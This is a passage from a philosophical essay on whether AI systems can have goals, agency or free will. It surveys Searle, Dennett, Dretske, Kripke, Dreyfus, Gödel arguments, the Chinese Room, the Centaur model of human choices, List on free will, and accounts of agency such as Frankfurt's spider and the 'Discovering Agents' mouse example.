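On Searle's view, the robot's goals are only derived from yours, however clever it becomes. Dennett replied that our own goals are derived in the same way. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. We have eyes, fears and appetites because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve you, then ours are derived because we exist to preserve our genes. But genes intend nothing, and natural selection, the original source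 of our purposes, has no purposes of its own.

A defender of Searle can say that this argument uses "derived" in two senses. The road sign borrows its meaning from people who mean something by it. We can't borrow meaning from natural selection, because it doesn't mean anything. It produced creatures that have meaning of their own, much as a factory produces lamps that give off their own light.

This is a good answer, but if a process with no mind can produce creatures whose purposes are their own, then the fact that engineers produced the robot doesn't show that its purposes aren't its own. Searle could accept this. He never denied that people might build a machine with a mind, only that running a program would be enough to make one. He thought that such a machine would need causal powers like those of a brain. But then the objection to the robot has to be that it is made of the wrong things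 or organised in the wrong way, not that its purposes came from you.

The defender might also appeal to how thinking feels. Nora doesn't need an interpreter to tell her that she is thinking about a horse. That seems true in ordinary cases, but it doesn't help with Jones, because his thought would feel the same whether it was about horses or schmorses.

A better objection to Dennett may be that if thoughts have meaning only because someone interprets them, the interpreter's thoughts need another interpreter, and so on for ever. Dennett can reply that the pattern in Nora's behaviour exists even if nobody looks for it, which stops the regress. He must then say the same about the robot if it behaves in an equally rich pattern for four hundred years, which he was happy to do.

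### Functions that come from learning

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske took a middle position. They thought some states have meaning without an interpreter, but that this meaning comes from those states' history rather than from a special power of brains.

Millikan's account starts with biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because hearts survived and spread through pumping, and the noise made no difference. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed to perform its function, even if nobody knows that hearts exist. Millikan treated beliefs and other inner states similarly. They have functions because earlier states of the same kind helped their owners by performing them, so they too can fail.

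Dretske emphasized learning within a single life. Suppose a blue jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards it avoids monarchs. A state in its brain that responds to orange and black wings now controls whether the bird eats, because that state accompanied a meal that made it sick. Dretske would say that this state has acquired the function of indicating such butterflies. If the jay then refuses a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, it has made a mistake by a standard that no person had to set.

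The thermostat's strip also responds to something and controls something. But it controls the heater because an engineer knew that the strip bent with the temperature and wired it up. The explanation depends on what the engineer knew and wanted, so on Dretske's account a hand-wired thermostat has only the function that people gave it.

A trained network is a harder case. Suppose that, early in training, some quantity inside a language model happens to rise when the text is in French. French words usually follow other French words, so the training program reduces the model's errors by giving this quantity more influence on its guesses. No engineer decided that part of the network should track French, and perhaps no engineer knows that it does. The quantity came to do this job because it did it well, much as the state in the jay's brain did. If it also rises for a passage of Catalan, that looks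 like an error by the standard of the network's own history.

Engineers did choose what counts as an error in training, a little like the farmers who chose which dogs to breed from. But the jay didn't choose what would make it vomit either, and Dretske's account doesn't require it to. Dretske himself wrote in 1985 that even the most sophisticated machines of the time lacked something essential that people have. Those machines mostly ran on rules that programmers had written, however, so his verdict doesn't settle what his theory implies about machines that learn.

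The larger problem is that something can have a function without having a goal. A heart's function is to pump, but it doesn't want to pump. If Dretske's account covers the network, one of the network's states may really be about French, but nothing in the network wants anything yet. Dretske explained wanting in terms of reward. Roughly, a creature wants food if it is in a state in which getting food strengthens whatever behaviour led to the food. Schroeder's theory of desire is similar. Engineers often train language models partly by reward, so on theories like these a model might have something like a desire during training. It is less clear whether it still would after training, when the engineers have fixed the numbers and success no longer strengthens anything.

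Even then, training wouldn't have taught the model to pursue the ticket itself, because Nora asked for it this morning, long after training ended. At most, training gave the model a general tendency to do what users ask. Similarly, an employee whose boss decides what she does on Tuesday can make that task her own because she wants to keep her job. If the model has any goal of its own, it is probably the general one of doing what users ask, and getting the ticket is part of that.

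Explaining meaning by history also faces a well-known objection. If lightning struck a blank memory chip and by luck left it with exactly the same numbers as a trained network, the two would give the same answers to every question. But the chip would have no history of learning or selection, so on this theory its states would have no functions and would not be about anything. Some people accept this result, and others take it as a sign that the theory is wrong. Searle objected to functions for a different reason. He thought that nature contains only causes, and that we say the heart is "for" pumping because we value survival. If he was right, Millikan and Dretske have not found a standard that is independent of observers.

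### Does wanting need a living body?

The Conversation essay uses a different standard, staying alive. It argues that living things have goals because they constantly rebuild their own bodies. Simple signals about food and warmth lead to pain and pleasure, and eventually to symbolic thought. An AI agent's information-processing has no such connection to the hardware it runs on.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made an early version of this argument in the 1950s, when some scientists were claiming that homing torpedoes had purposes because they steered by feedback. Jonas replied that a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps going, because it must constantly replace its own material. So an organism needs things, and Jonas thought that only a being with needs could have purposes. Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life*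 (2007). A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar is food because of what the bacterium must do to survive, not because of anything in the molecule itself, and nobody has to interpret it as food.

John Haugeland put the point about caring more bluntly in 1979, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was explaining why they couldn't understand ordinary stories. He thought that understanding a story takes a reader who cares about things such as what sort of person they are. Dennett counted Haugeland as an ally in the dispute about original intentionality, so one can think that computers don't care about anything without agreeing with Searle about what gives thoughts their meaning.

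More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living things. Engineers can copy a program to another computer and it will run the same way, but nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is, because its cells are busy keeping themselves alive and much of its activity regulates the body. Big Think's *How the “mind-body problem” impacts the future of AI* similarly contrasts an AI model, which can pilot a thousand robot bodies at once, with a person, who doesn't pilot a body at all. It is hard to say what the model has lost if one of the robots falls off a cliff.

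Seth's argument is about consciousness, and it bears on goals only if wanting something requires consciousness. Strawson thinks it does, while Schroeder's theory allows that it might not. Like Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness requires biology, in particular the large-scale rhythmic activity of a nervous system. But he says in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) that AI agents can be "cognitively extraordinary" without the beginnings of an inner life.

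Functionalists reply that the argument explains how wanting arose in animals, which is different from what wanting is. Flight in birds evolved with feathers, for example, but aeroplanes fly without them. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* describes the functionalist view that the mind is what the mind does, so a silicon mind that could do everything a biological one does would be a mind in the same sense. Functionalists don't have to say that present systems qualify. The article expresses doubt that they do, largely because their memory works so differently from ours.

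Searle answered that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Functionalists reply that some simulations are the real thing. A computer that simulates adding up a restaurant bill, for example, has added it up. (Searle denied even this, as his remark about 2 and 2 shows.) Wanting might be like rain, in which case even a perfect simulation of it isn't the real thing, or like addition, in which case a good enough simulation is. Neither side can show which it is in a way the other accepts.

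The argument from life must also account for people whose goals work against their survival. A hunger striker wants a change in the law and is prepared to starve for it. Her goal is plainly her own, even though the idea that the law is unjust may have come from other people and pursuing the goal is destroying her body. According to the essay, an ant at least seems to care about its own life, but workers of some ant species burst their bodies to cover attackers in a sticky poison.

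A defender can say that not every goal has to serve survival, as long as the capacity to care grew out of it. On this view, the hunger striker wouldn't care about the law if she had never cared about food, warmth and other people. That is plausible, but it only explains how she came to want things. If she can now have a goal that does nothing for her body, her body's needs no longer determine whether she succeeds. The defender can add that her strike is a sacrifice only because she has a life to lose. That is also plausible, but it explains why refusing food is so hard for her, not why she wants the law to change. It may still be that a system can come to have such goals only by starting with a body to keep alive. Showing this would take more than the facts about how animals developed, since animals are the only systems that everyone agrees have goals of their own.

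Jonas and the essay could also disagree with a functionalist less than they seem to. The essay allows that an artificial form of life might be conscious. Suppose the robot that must last until 2401 had to keep rebuilding its own parts from whatever it found, and would fall apart if it stopped. It would then have something to lose, even though you had designed it to save yourself.

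## Is the human mind itself only following rules?

One common reason for saying that a computer wants nothing is that it only follows rules. Its program and the state of its circuits determine what it does next, so wanting seems to play no part. But some people think the human mind also only follows rules.

The idea that the mind only follows rules is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason "is nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. In a later book he described someone who sees a thing far off. At first she knows only that it is a body. When it moves by itself she adds the idea of life, and when it speaks she adds the idea of reason. The sum is the idea of a human being.

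A century later a French doctor, Julien Offray de La Mettrie, went further in *Man a Machine* (1747). René Descartes had held that animals are machines but that people also have an immaterial soul. La Mettrie saw no need for this exception. He pointed out that fever, opium and hunger all change how people think, which would be odd if the body did not do the thinking.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any calculation a person can do with pencil, paper and fixed instructions. In 1950 he compared the mind to an onion. We can explain some of the mind's operations mechanically, so we peel those off to look for the real mind underneath, and find another skin. If we eventually reach a skin with nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing offered this as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a proof.

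### The argument from parity

If people are like machines in this way, the common reason for denying that machines want anything proves too much:

1. Anything that only follows rules wants nothing.
2. People only follow rules.
3. So people want nothing.

Nora wants tea, so the conclusion is false, and at least one premise must be false too. Anyone who rejects the first premise can no longer say that a computer wants nothing because it follows rules. Rejecting the second means having to say what people do besides following rules, and why computers can't do it. Dennett pressed the point, writing that "we are each made of mindless robots and nothing else" and describing the human body as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

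But "follows rules" can mean several things, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both premises. Someone who says that Nora follows rules could be making any of these claims:

- Her brain obeys the laws of physics.
- Some rule describes what she does, such as "she has tea at four".
- Her mind runs a program, so that her thoughts are steps in a computation.
- A rule guides her, as when she moves a bishop diagonally because she knows that bishops move that way.

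These claims can come apart:

| | The Moon | A calculator | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| It obeys physical laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule describes what it does | Yes, very exactly | Yes | Partly |
| It runs a program | No | Yes | Disputed |
| A rule guides it | No | Disputed | Sometimes |

If following rules means obeying physics, the second premise is true unless people have immaterial souls. But then the first premise is false, because Nora's brain obeys physics and she wants tea. If it means behaving as a rule describes, Nora can still want things, since she may have tea at four every day because she wants it. Being guided by a rule usually involves wanting something, as when a chess player keeps to the rules because she wants to play chess.

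A defender of the tool view can still argue that running a program is not enough to make something want anything, and that people do more than run programs. Most of the classic objections to mechanical minds are meant to support one of these two claims.

### Red lights and quaddition

Turing reconstructed an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. A driver knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty light may show both. She may decide that stopping is safest, but stopping may cause a further difficulty that no rule covers. The argument goes that people would be no better than machines if they had a complete set of rules to live by, and that they are not machines because they have no such set.

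Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every case, but it doesn't follow that people aren't machines. He suspected that people accept this argument because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People wouldn't be machines if no laws of behaviour covered them, but such laws could still cover them in situations where they have no rule of conduct.

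He also thought we could never be sure we had searched long enough to say there are no such laws. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. So something can run on a short program even if nobody watching it can work out the rules.

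The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a difficulty in the other direction, in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that Nora has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she has made a mistake, because until now she has used "plus" to mean quaddition:

x quadded to y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

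x quadded to y = 5, otherwise

Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition" raises the problem of what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. Quaddition gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 by addition and 5 by quaddition. Every sum she has done fits both rules, so what makes it true that she was adding all along?

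She could say that she learned to add by counting, for example by putting 68 marbles with 57 more and counting them all. The sceptic answers that she has only ever counted small heaps, so perhaps "count" also meant something else. She could say that she has always been disposed to answer 125. But when she is tired she is disposed to forget to carry the one, and that doesn't make her tired answers right. Her dispositions determine what she will say, but a rule is supposed to determine which answer is right.

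Opening up a calculator wouldn't answer the sceptic either. Its parts will eventually wear out, and it will give wrong answers. Those answers will be wrong only because its makers meant it to add, much as the coin machine in Panama made mistakes only by its owners' standards.

Kripke's solution, which most commentators doubt was Wittgenstein's, is that no fact about Nora alone settles whether she is adding. People count her as adding because her answers agree with theirs and she accepts correction when they don't. This account does not obviously exclude machines. Whether or not the solution works, the puzzle shows that a record of what someone has done, however long, does not reveal which rule they were following, or whether any rule was guiding them.

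### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that people do most things well only once they stop using rules. In an example he and his brother Stuart used, a learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine and the feel of the hill, often while talking, and can't state a rule that fits what she does.

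The brothers tested this on a chess master, Julio Kaplan. He added up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding can't have left him much attention for calculating moves.

Dreyfus also argued that we can't apply every rule by following another rule. "Keep your distance in bad weather" is no use to a driver who can't recognise bad weather. If recognising it takes another rule, applying that rule takes a third, and so on. At some point she must see what to do without relying on another rule.

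Defenders of the view that the mind is mechanical replied that its rules may be unconscious. English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", though few of them could explain why. Dreyfus answered that a rule can describe a skill even if the person who has the skill isn't using the rule, consciously or unconsciously. He accepted that the laws of physics apply to the brain, but they also apply to the planets, which don't solve equations to orbit the sun.

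Neural networks have shown that he was partly right, but this doesn't help the case against machines. A language model puts adjectives in the right order without being given rules for ordering them, so a skill needn't come from explicit rules about that skill. But the network still runs on an ordinary computer, which follows instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, none of which mention adjectives. The Dreyfus brothers accepted in 1988 that networks escape the objection to explicit rules. They still doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had a similar body and similar needs.

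### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S could prove G, it would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, it can't prove G, and G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It goes roughly like this:

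1. Suppose that Nora's mathematical reasoning is the work of a program, and let S be the system of everything the program can prove.
2. S can't prove its own Gödel statement, G.
3. Nora can see that G is true.
4. So Nora can do something that S can't, and her reasoning is not the work of that program. The same goes for any other program.

The third step is the weak point. Nora can see that if S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that S is consistent. Since S is supposed to be all her mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that she never contradicts herself. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that the argument need only concern the methods they regard as beyond doubt. But Gottlob Frege regarded the basis of his system for arithmetic as secure until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote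 to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

Turing had already responded to a version of the argument in 1950. He had proved that any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, must fail on certain questions about what other machines will do. Critics inferred that the human intellect is superior, but Turing pointed out that they had stated "without any sort of proof" that it has no such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question a machine fails on has outdone only that machine, and other machines may be cleverer than she is.

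He also noted that a machine in perfect working order can still type a false statement. Language models often do this, and they contradict themselves too. Gödel's theorem sets limits on consistent systems, but a language model's assertions over a week of conversations are not consistent, even though its program runs exactly as written. Nora's assertions may be inconsistent too. So if her mind is a program, it could be one that sometimes gets mathematics wrong and sometimes sees that a Gödel statement is true.

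In any case, the Gödel argument is about mathematical insight, and dogs want food without being able to see that a Gödel statement is true. If wanting required something that no program could supply, dogs would have to have it too, so it couldn't be mathematical insight of this kind.

### The Chinese Room

In his Chinese Room argument, from 1980, Searle allows that a program might answer questions as well as any person. Suppose that Nora, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside push notes in Chinese under the door. She looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it lists as a reply, and pushes them back. The book is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but Nora has no idea what the conversation is about.

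Nora has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols by their shape. So Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. It can't be enough for intentions either, since an intention has to be about something. Nobody in the room intends to recommend the noodles, although Nora does intend to copy the shapes correctly.

The systems reply is that Nora is only one part of the system, so we shouldn't expect her to understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the book and the notes, does understand it. Searle answered that if she memorised the book and worked outdoors, she would contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

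Defenders of the systems reply think that she would have two sets of abilities in one head, with almost no contact between them. If asked in English whether she likes noodles, she says yes. If asked in Chinese, she may write a fluent no without knowing it. Her report in English that she understands no Chinese is therefore poor evidence about whatever produces the Chinese answers. Searle thought it absurd to suppose that anything in her understood Chinese.

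Comparing the room to a brain slightly supports those who think the room understands. No single neuron in Nora's head understands English, but she does, so a whole can understand what none of its parts understands. It doesn't follow that the room is such a whole, and Searle thought the room lacked the causal powers of a brain.

With a modern language model, the book would list billions of numbers and contain no instructions about Chinese. Nora would follow its instructions to turn each note into numbers, multiply and add for what might be thousands of years, and turn the result back into Chinese. In 1990, Searle considered neural networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people who pass signals to one another as neurons do. None of them understands Chinese, and he thought the gymnasium didn't either.

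He was right that replacing rules with numbers doesn't guarantee understanding, but it does remove some of the appeal of his story. The original room sounds like someone using a phrasebook, which plainly understands nothing. Training a network builds some structure that reflects how Chinese words relate to each other and to much else that people write about. Nora couldn't learn by doing the sums whether that structure amounts to understanding, just as a surgeon couldn't learn what a patient believes by touching her brain.

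### Predicting sixty thousand people

One way to look for rules that the mind might follow is to try to predict what people will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) does this using 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, including the instructions and every choice that each participant made. The experiments contain more than ten million choices by just over 60,000 people. Many of them are gambling games, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out at different rates.

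The researchers then created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training error, so the model didn't learn to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

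They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, they looked at how much probability a model had given to what the person really did:

score = −log(probability of the person's actual choice)

Centaur scored 0.44 on average, where lower is better, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

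Centaur also did better than its rivals on altered experiments, in which a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets and a game with two options gained a third. The researchers had kept logical reasoning out of the training data, but Centaur still beat Llama on questions based on the American law school admission test. However, on those questions it typically assigned a probability of only about 19% to the answers people actually gave.

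Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than reproducing their behaviour. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after fifty plays. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" correctly predicts nearly every choice a sensible player makes, missing only her switch to the other machine. But a program that used this rule to make its own choices would never switch.

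Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, made Centaur play a game like this by itself. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying. They compared it with a simple learning model rather than with people. They also tried a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Centaur didn't show that pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored and explored much as people do when it played the same game. The two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves and about what its behaviour means.

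Researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur was using the instructions (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025). They took four of the tasks it was best at and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. On all four, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. It did better with the true instructions, so they did affect its predictions. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as how often people repeat or alternate.

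This makes it doubtful that Centaur is doing what the participants did. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares it to someone who reads the beginning of a story about a psychology experiment and guesses how it ends. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought. They point out that a proper theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict people with such memories as well as it predicts real people.

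Centaur can be useful even if its critics are right. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using such models to try out experiments before running them on people, provided that researchers keep checking the results against human data. But Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that a model can predict behavior well without explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score. According to Oh and Linzen (2026), as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, partly because they remember far more text than any reader could.

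An experiment in Binz and colleagues' paper shows why predicting people's choices doesn't reveal the process behind them. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them well. With help from Centaur and another language model, the researchers arrived at a short formula that combines two habits, counting the good ratings and trusting the best expert. The formula fits the choices about as well as Centaur, a network of seventy billion numbers, does. The participants may have been using neither the formula nor the network's computation. Similarly, Nora's sums didn't settle whether she was adding or quadding.

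Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that the mind is a program. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and the Moon isn't running one.

### Can a rule-bound system decide?

Suppose that Nora's mind is a program all the same, and a deterministic one, so that its state at one moment fixes its state at the next. It may seem that she can't then decide to have tea, because the tea was always going to happen. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that she can, and that a machine might too. He thinks that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

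1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. His intention to vote yes controls his arm because without it the arm would stay down, and with it the arm would go up even if other things were slightly different. The exact pattern of firing in his neurons meets the first condition less well, because if a few neurons had fired differently, he would probably still have had the intention and raised his arm. So he thinks the intention explains the action better than the exact firing pattern does, although neurons make up the intention.

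Determinism is mainly a threat to alternative possibilities. List's answer is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose that Nora is thirsty and has tea and coffee in the cupboard. Many states of her brain fit that description, but for simplicity imagine only two:

brain state A → she makes tea

brain state B → she makes coffee

Each brain state has a single outcome. But "thirsty, with tea and coffee in the cupboard" fits both states, so at that level of description either outcome is possible. List argues that this is the level that matters for free will, because we use it to explain what people do as agents. If List is right, deterministic circuits don't prevent a computer from having alternatives, just as a deterministic brain wouldn't prevent Nora from having them.

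Free-will sceptics, such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, hold that nobody has the kind of control over their choices that free will requires. A sceptic can answer List by comparing Nora to a tossed coin. If we say only that someone tossed the coin, it could land either way, even though exactly how it left her thumb allows only one result, and nobody thinks this makes the coin free. Likewise, describing Nora less precisely doesn't give her a power that she lacks under the precise description. If she was in brain state A, she was going to make tea, and she didn't choose to be in brain state A.

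List can reply that the coin fails his other two conditions, since it has no beliefs or desires that could control how it lands. He also argues that every science of human behaviour has to treat people as choosing between options, which gives us a reason to think the options are real, just as we believe in gravity because of what it explains. A sceptic may agree that we need to talk about options to understand each other, but still deny that anyone is ultimately responsible for the brain state they were in. List thinks that ultimate responsibility would require control over one's entire past, which no judge requires before convicting a thief.

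This dispute is largely about how much control a choice requires to count as "free", and it matters less to the question about machines than it may seem to. If the sceptics are right, neither people nor machines have free will, so free will doesn't distinguish them. Sceptics can also deny that Nora chose freely without denying that she wanted tea, because their explanations of why people want things assume that people do want them.

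List thinks a choice can be free even if it is predictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know that he will order something else in a restaurant, but what he orders is still up to him. On this view, Centaur would not threaten anyone's free will even if it predicted all their choices. Many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them, but List doesn't think this rules out agency. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

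List excludes the thermostat and the chess program from having free will. We can describe the chess program as choosing the best move, or as following a fixed rule that turns each position on the board into the next. The second description is plainer and explains the moves just as well, so List sees no need to credit the program with free will, even though it passes Dennett's test for an intentional system. He admits in a footnote that this may be too quick. If we can state the fixed rule only by mentioning the program's goal, the explanation still includes that goal.

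We often can't explain what people do without referring to their choices, and List says that the same could be true of a sufficiently complex AI system. List treats this need as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, to avoid implying that a machine could gain free will because nobody understood it and lose it once somebody did. But the evidence is weak if we need to refer to choices only because nobody has yet worked out how the machine operates.

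The parity argument has a similarly limited result. If Nora's mind is a program, then some programs want things, and "it only follows rules" is no reason to deny that a computer does. If her mind isn't a program, the tool view still needs an argument that no program could want anything, and the classic objections haven't supplied one that both sides accept. But the calculator on her desk also runs a program, and that is no reason to think it wants to add. Similarly, being made of carbon neither prevents a thing from being hard nor makes it hard. Diamond is hard and soot, which is mostly carbon, is soft because their atoms are arranged differently.

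## Where does agency begin?

People and computers may both run on rules, so rules alone can't separate the things that act from the things that merely move. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other ways to tell them apart. Six cases show how far the proposals disagree:

- A rock rolls into a drainpipe, happens to be exactly the right size, and stops the water.
- A thermostat switches on a heater when the room is cold.
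- A bacterium swims towards sugar.
- A spider walks across a table.
- A mouse looks for cheese.
- Nora decides at noon to have tea at four, and buys milk on the way home.

Nearly everyone agrees that Nora is an agent and that the rock isn't. The dispute is about the four cases in between.

On the standard view, an agent must be able to act intentionally, so Nora is an agent and the bacterium is not. The mouse is an agent only if mice form intentions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this requirement was too strict.

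### The spider and the strings

In a 1978 paper, Frankfurt compared a walking spider with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. The first spider is doing something, while something is happening to the second. People draw the same distinction between Nora raising her arm and somebody else lifting it. According to *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture notes, he held that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. So if spiders have no intentions, intention can't be what makes a movement an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's walk as a low-level kind of active doing, because the spider directly controls its legs and their movements have a purpose for it.

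A defender of the standard view can ask how we know that spiders lack intentions, as *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* also does. Some jumping spiders take a detour to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way, which looks a little like carrying out a plan. But Frankfurt could have made the same argument with an earthworm. The defender may do better to accept a weaker kind of agency that doesn't require intentions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says does seem to exist.

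If agency doesn't require intentions, it is less obvious why a thermostat doesn't count as an agent. It controls the heater and corrects the temperature when something disturbs it. Frankfurt's answer was that the creature itself must guide the movement, not just some mechanism inside it. When the light fades, a mechanism in Nora's eyes widens her pupils. This serves a purpose, but it isn't something she does. A thermostat has a mechanism too, but there seems to be no creature that the mechanism belongs to. To defend Frankfurt's answer, we have to explain what makes something a whole that can do things rather than a collection of parts.

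### A cell that makes its own edge

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer an account of this, and it puts the line lower than the spider. They start from a description that few people would dispute, that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
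2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity, and doesn't only undergo what its surroundings do to it.
3. Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms.

Many things count as individuals only because an observer decides what belongs to them. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer, for example, make up a workplace because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are connected, but what belongs to it "as a clock" still depends on people who want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots are individuals only in these ways, because their parts hold together and they do a job that a designer cares about. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this problem because it builds and repairs the membrane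 that separates it from the surrounding water.

The asymmetry condition separates a cell that bursts when water rushes into it from a cell that pumps ions out. The agent doesn't seem to be simply whatever supplies the energy. A gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, but gliding still seems to be something it does. It also isn't enough for a movement to start inside the body, since the tremors of Parkinson's disease start there but the patient as a whole doesn't produce them.

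The norms come from the system's need to sustain itself. A bacterium such as *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random, and it tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising. It therefore drifts towards food, which helps it survive and keep swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as an organisation that adapts its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even systems simpler than a living cell can meet this definition.

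The thermostat doesn't meet the three conditions, because a factory made its casing, Nora chose the temperature, and it will last just as well in a cold room. But as Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the conditions don't mention being alive. A machine that has to maintain itself could therefore meet them, although some people argue that only living things have goals.

This account explains why an agent is a unit and why it can succeed or fail without anyone watching. But it implies that a bacterium is an agent and that a machine that doesn't maintain itself is not, however cleverly the machine pursues a result. That distinction is of little use to someone who is playing chess against a computer, or trying to keep one out of a bank account, and needs to know what the computer will do next.

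### Is useful prediction enough?

Dennett's test is only whether the intentional stance is useful for prediction. Saying that the rock wants to stop the water predicts only that the rock will stay where it is, which we can already predict from its weight. The thermostat barely passes, since its feedback loop explains just as much. The stance is more useful for the spider and the mouse, and hard to do without for Nora. She might buy milk at any of five shops, borrow some, or ask her flatmate to bring it, and "she wants milk for her tea" covers all of these. Dennett saw no need for a sharp line anywhere on this scale.

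One objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation could predict Nora from her atoms without ever mentioning what she wants. It would be strange if their arrival stopped her being an agent. Dennett replied in 1981 with a story in which a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen next. They hear a woman on the phone ask her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracing an enormous number of particles, and cannot see how the human did it with so little information. Dennett concluded that the Martian would miss a real pattern in what people do.

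That is a good reply to the charge that agency is only a convenience. Another objection is that Dennett's test, at least as people usually apply it, depends on what a thing does and not on why it does it. The rock does exactly what a perfect water-stopper would do. We can tell this is an accident by asking what would have happened if the pipe had been wider.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent by this test, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe isn't, because it would be the same size whatever the width of the pipe.

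Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there instead:

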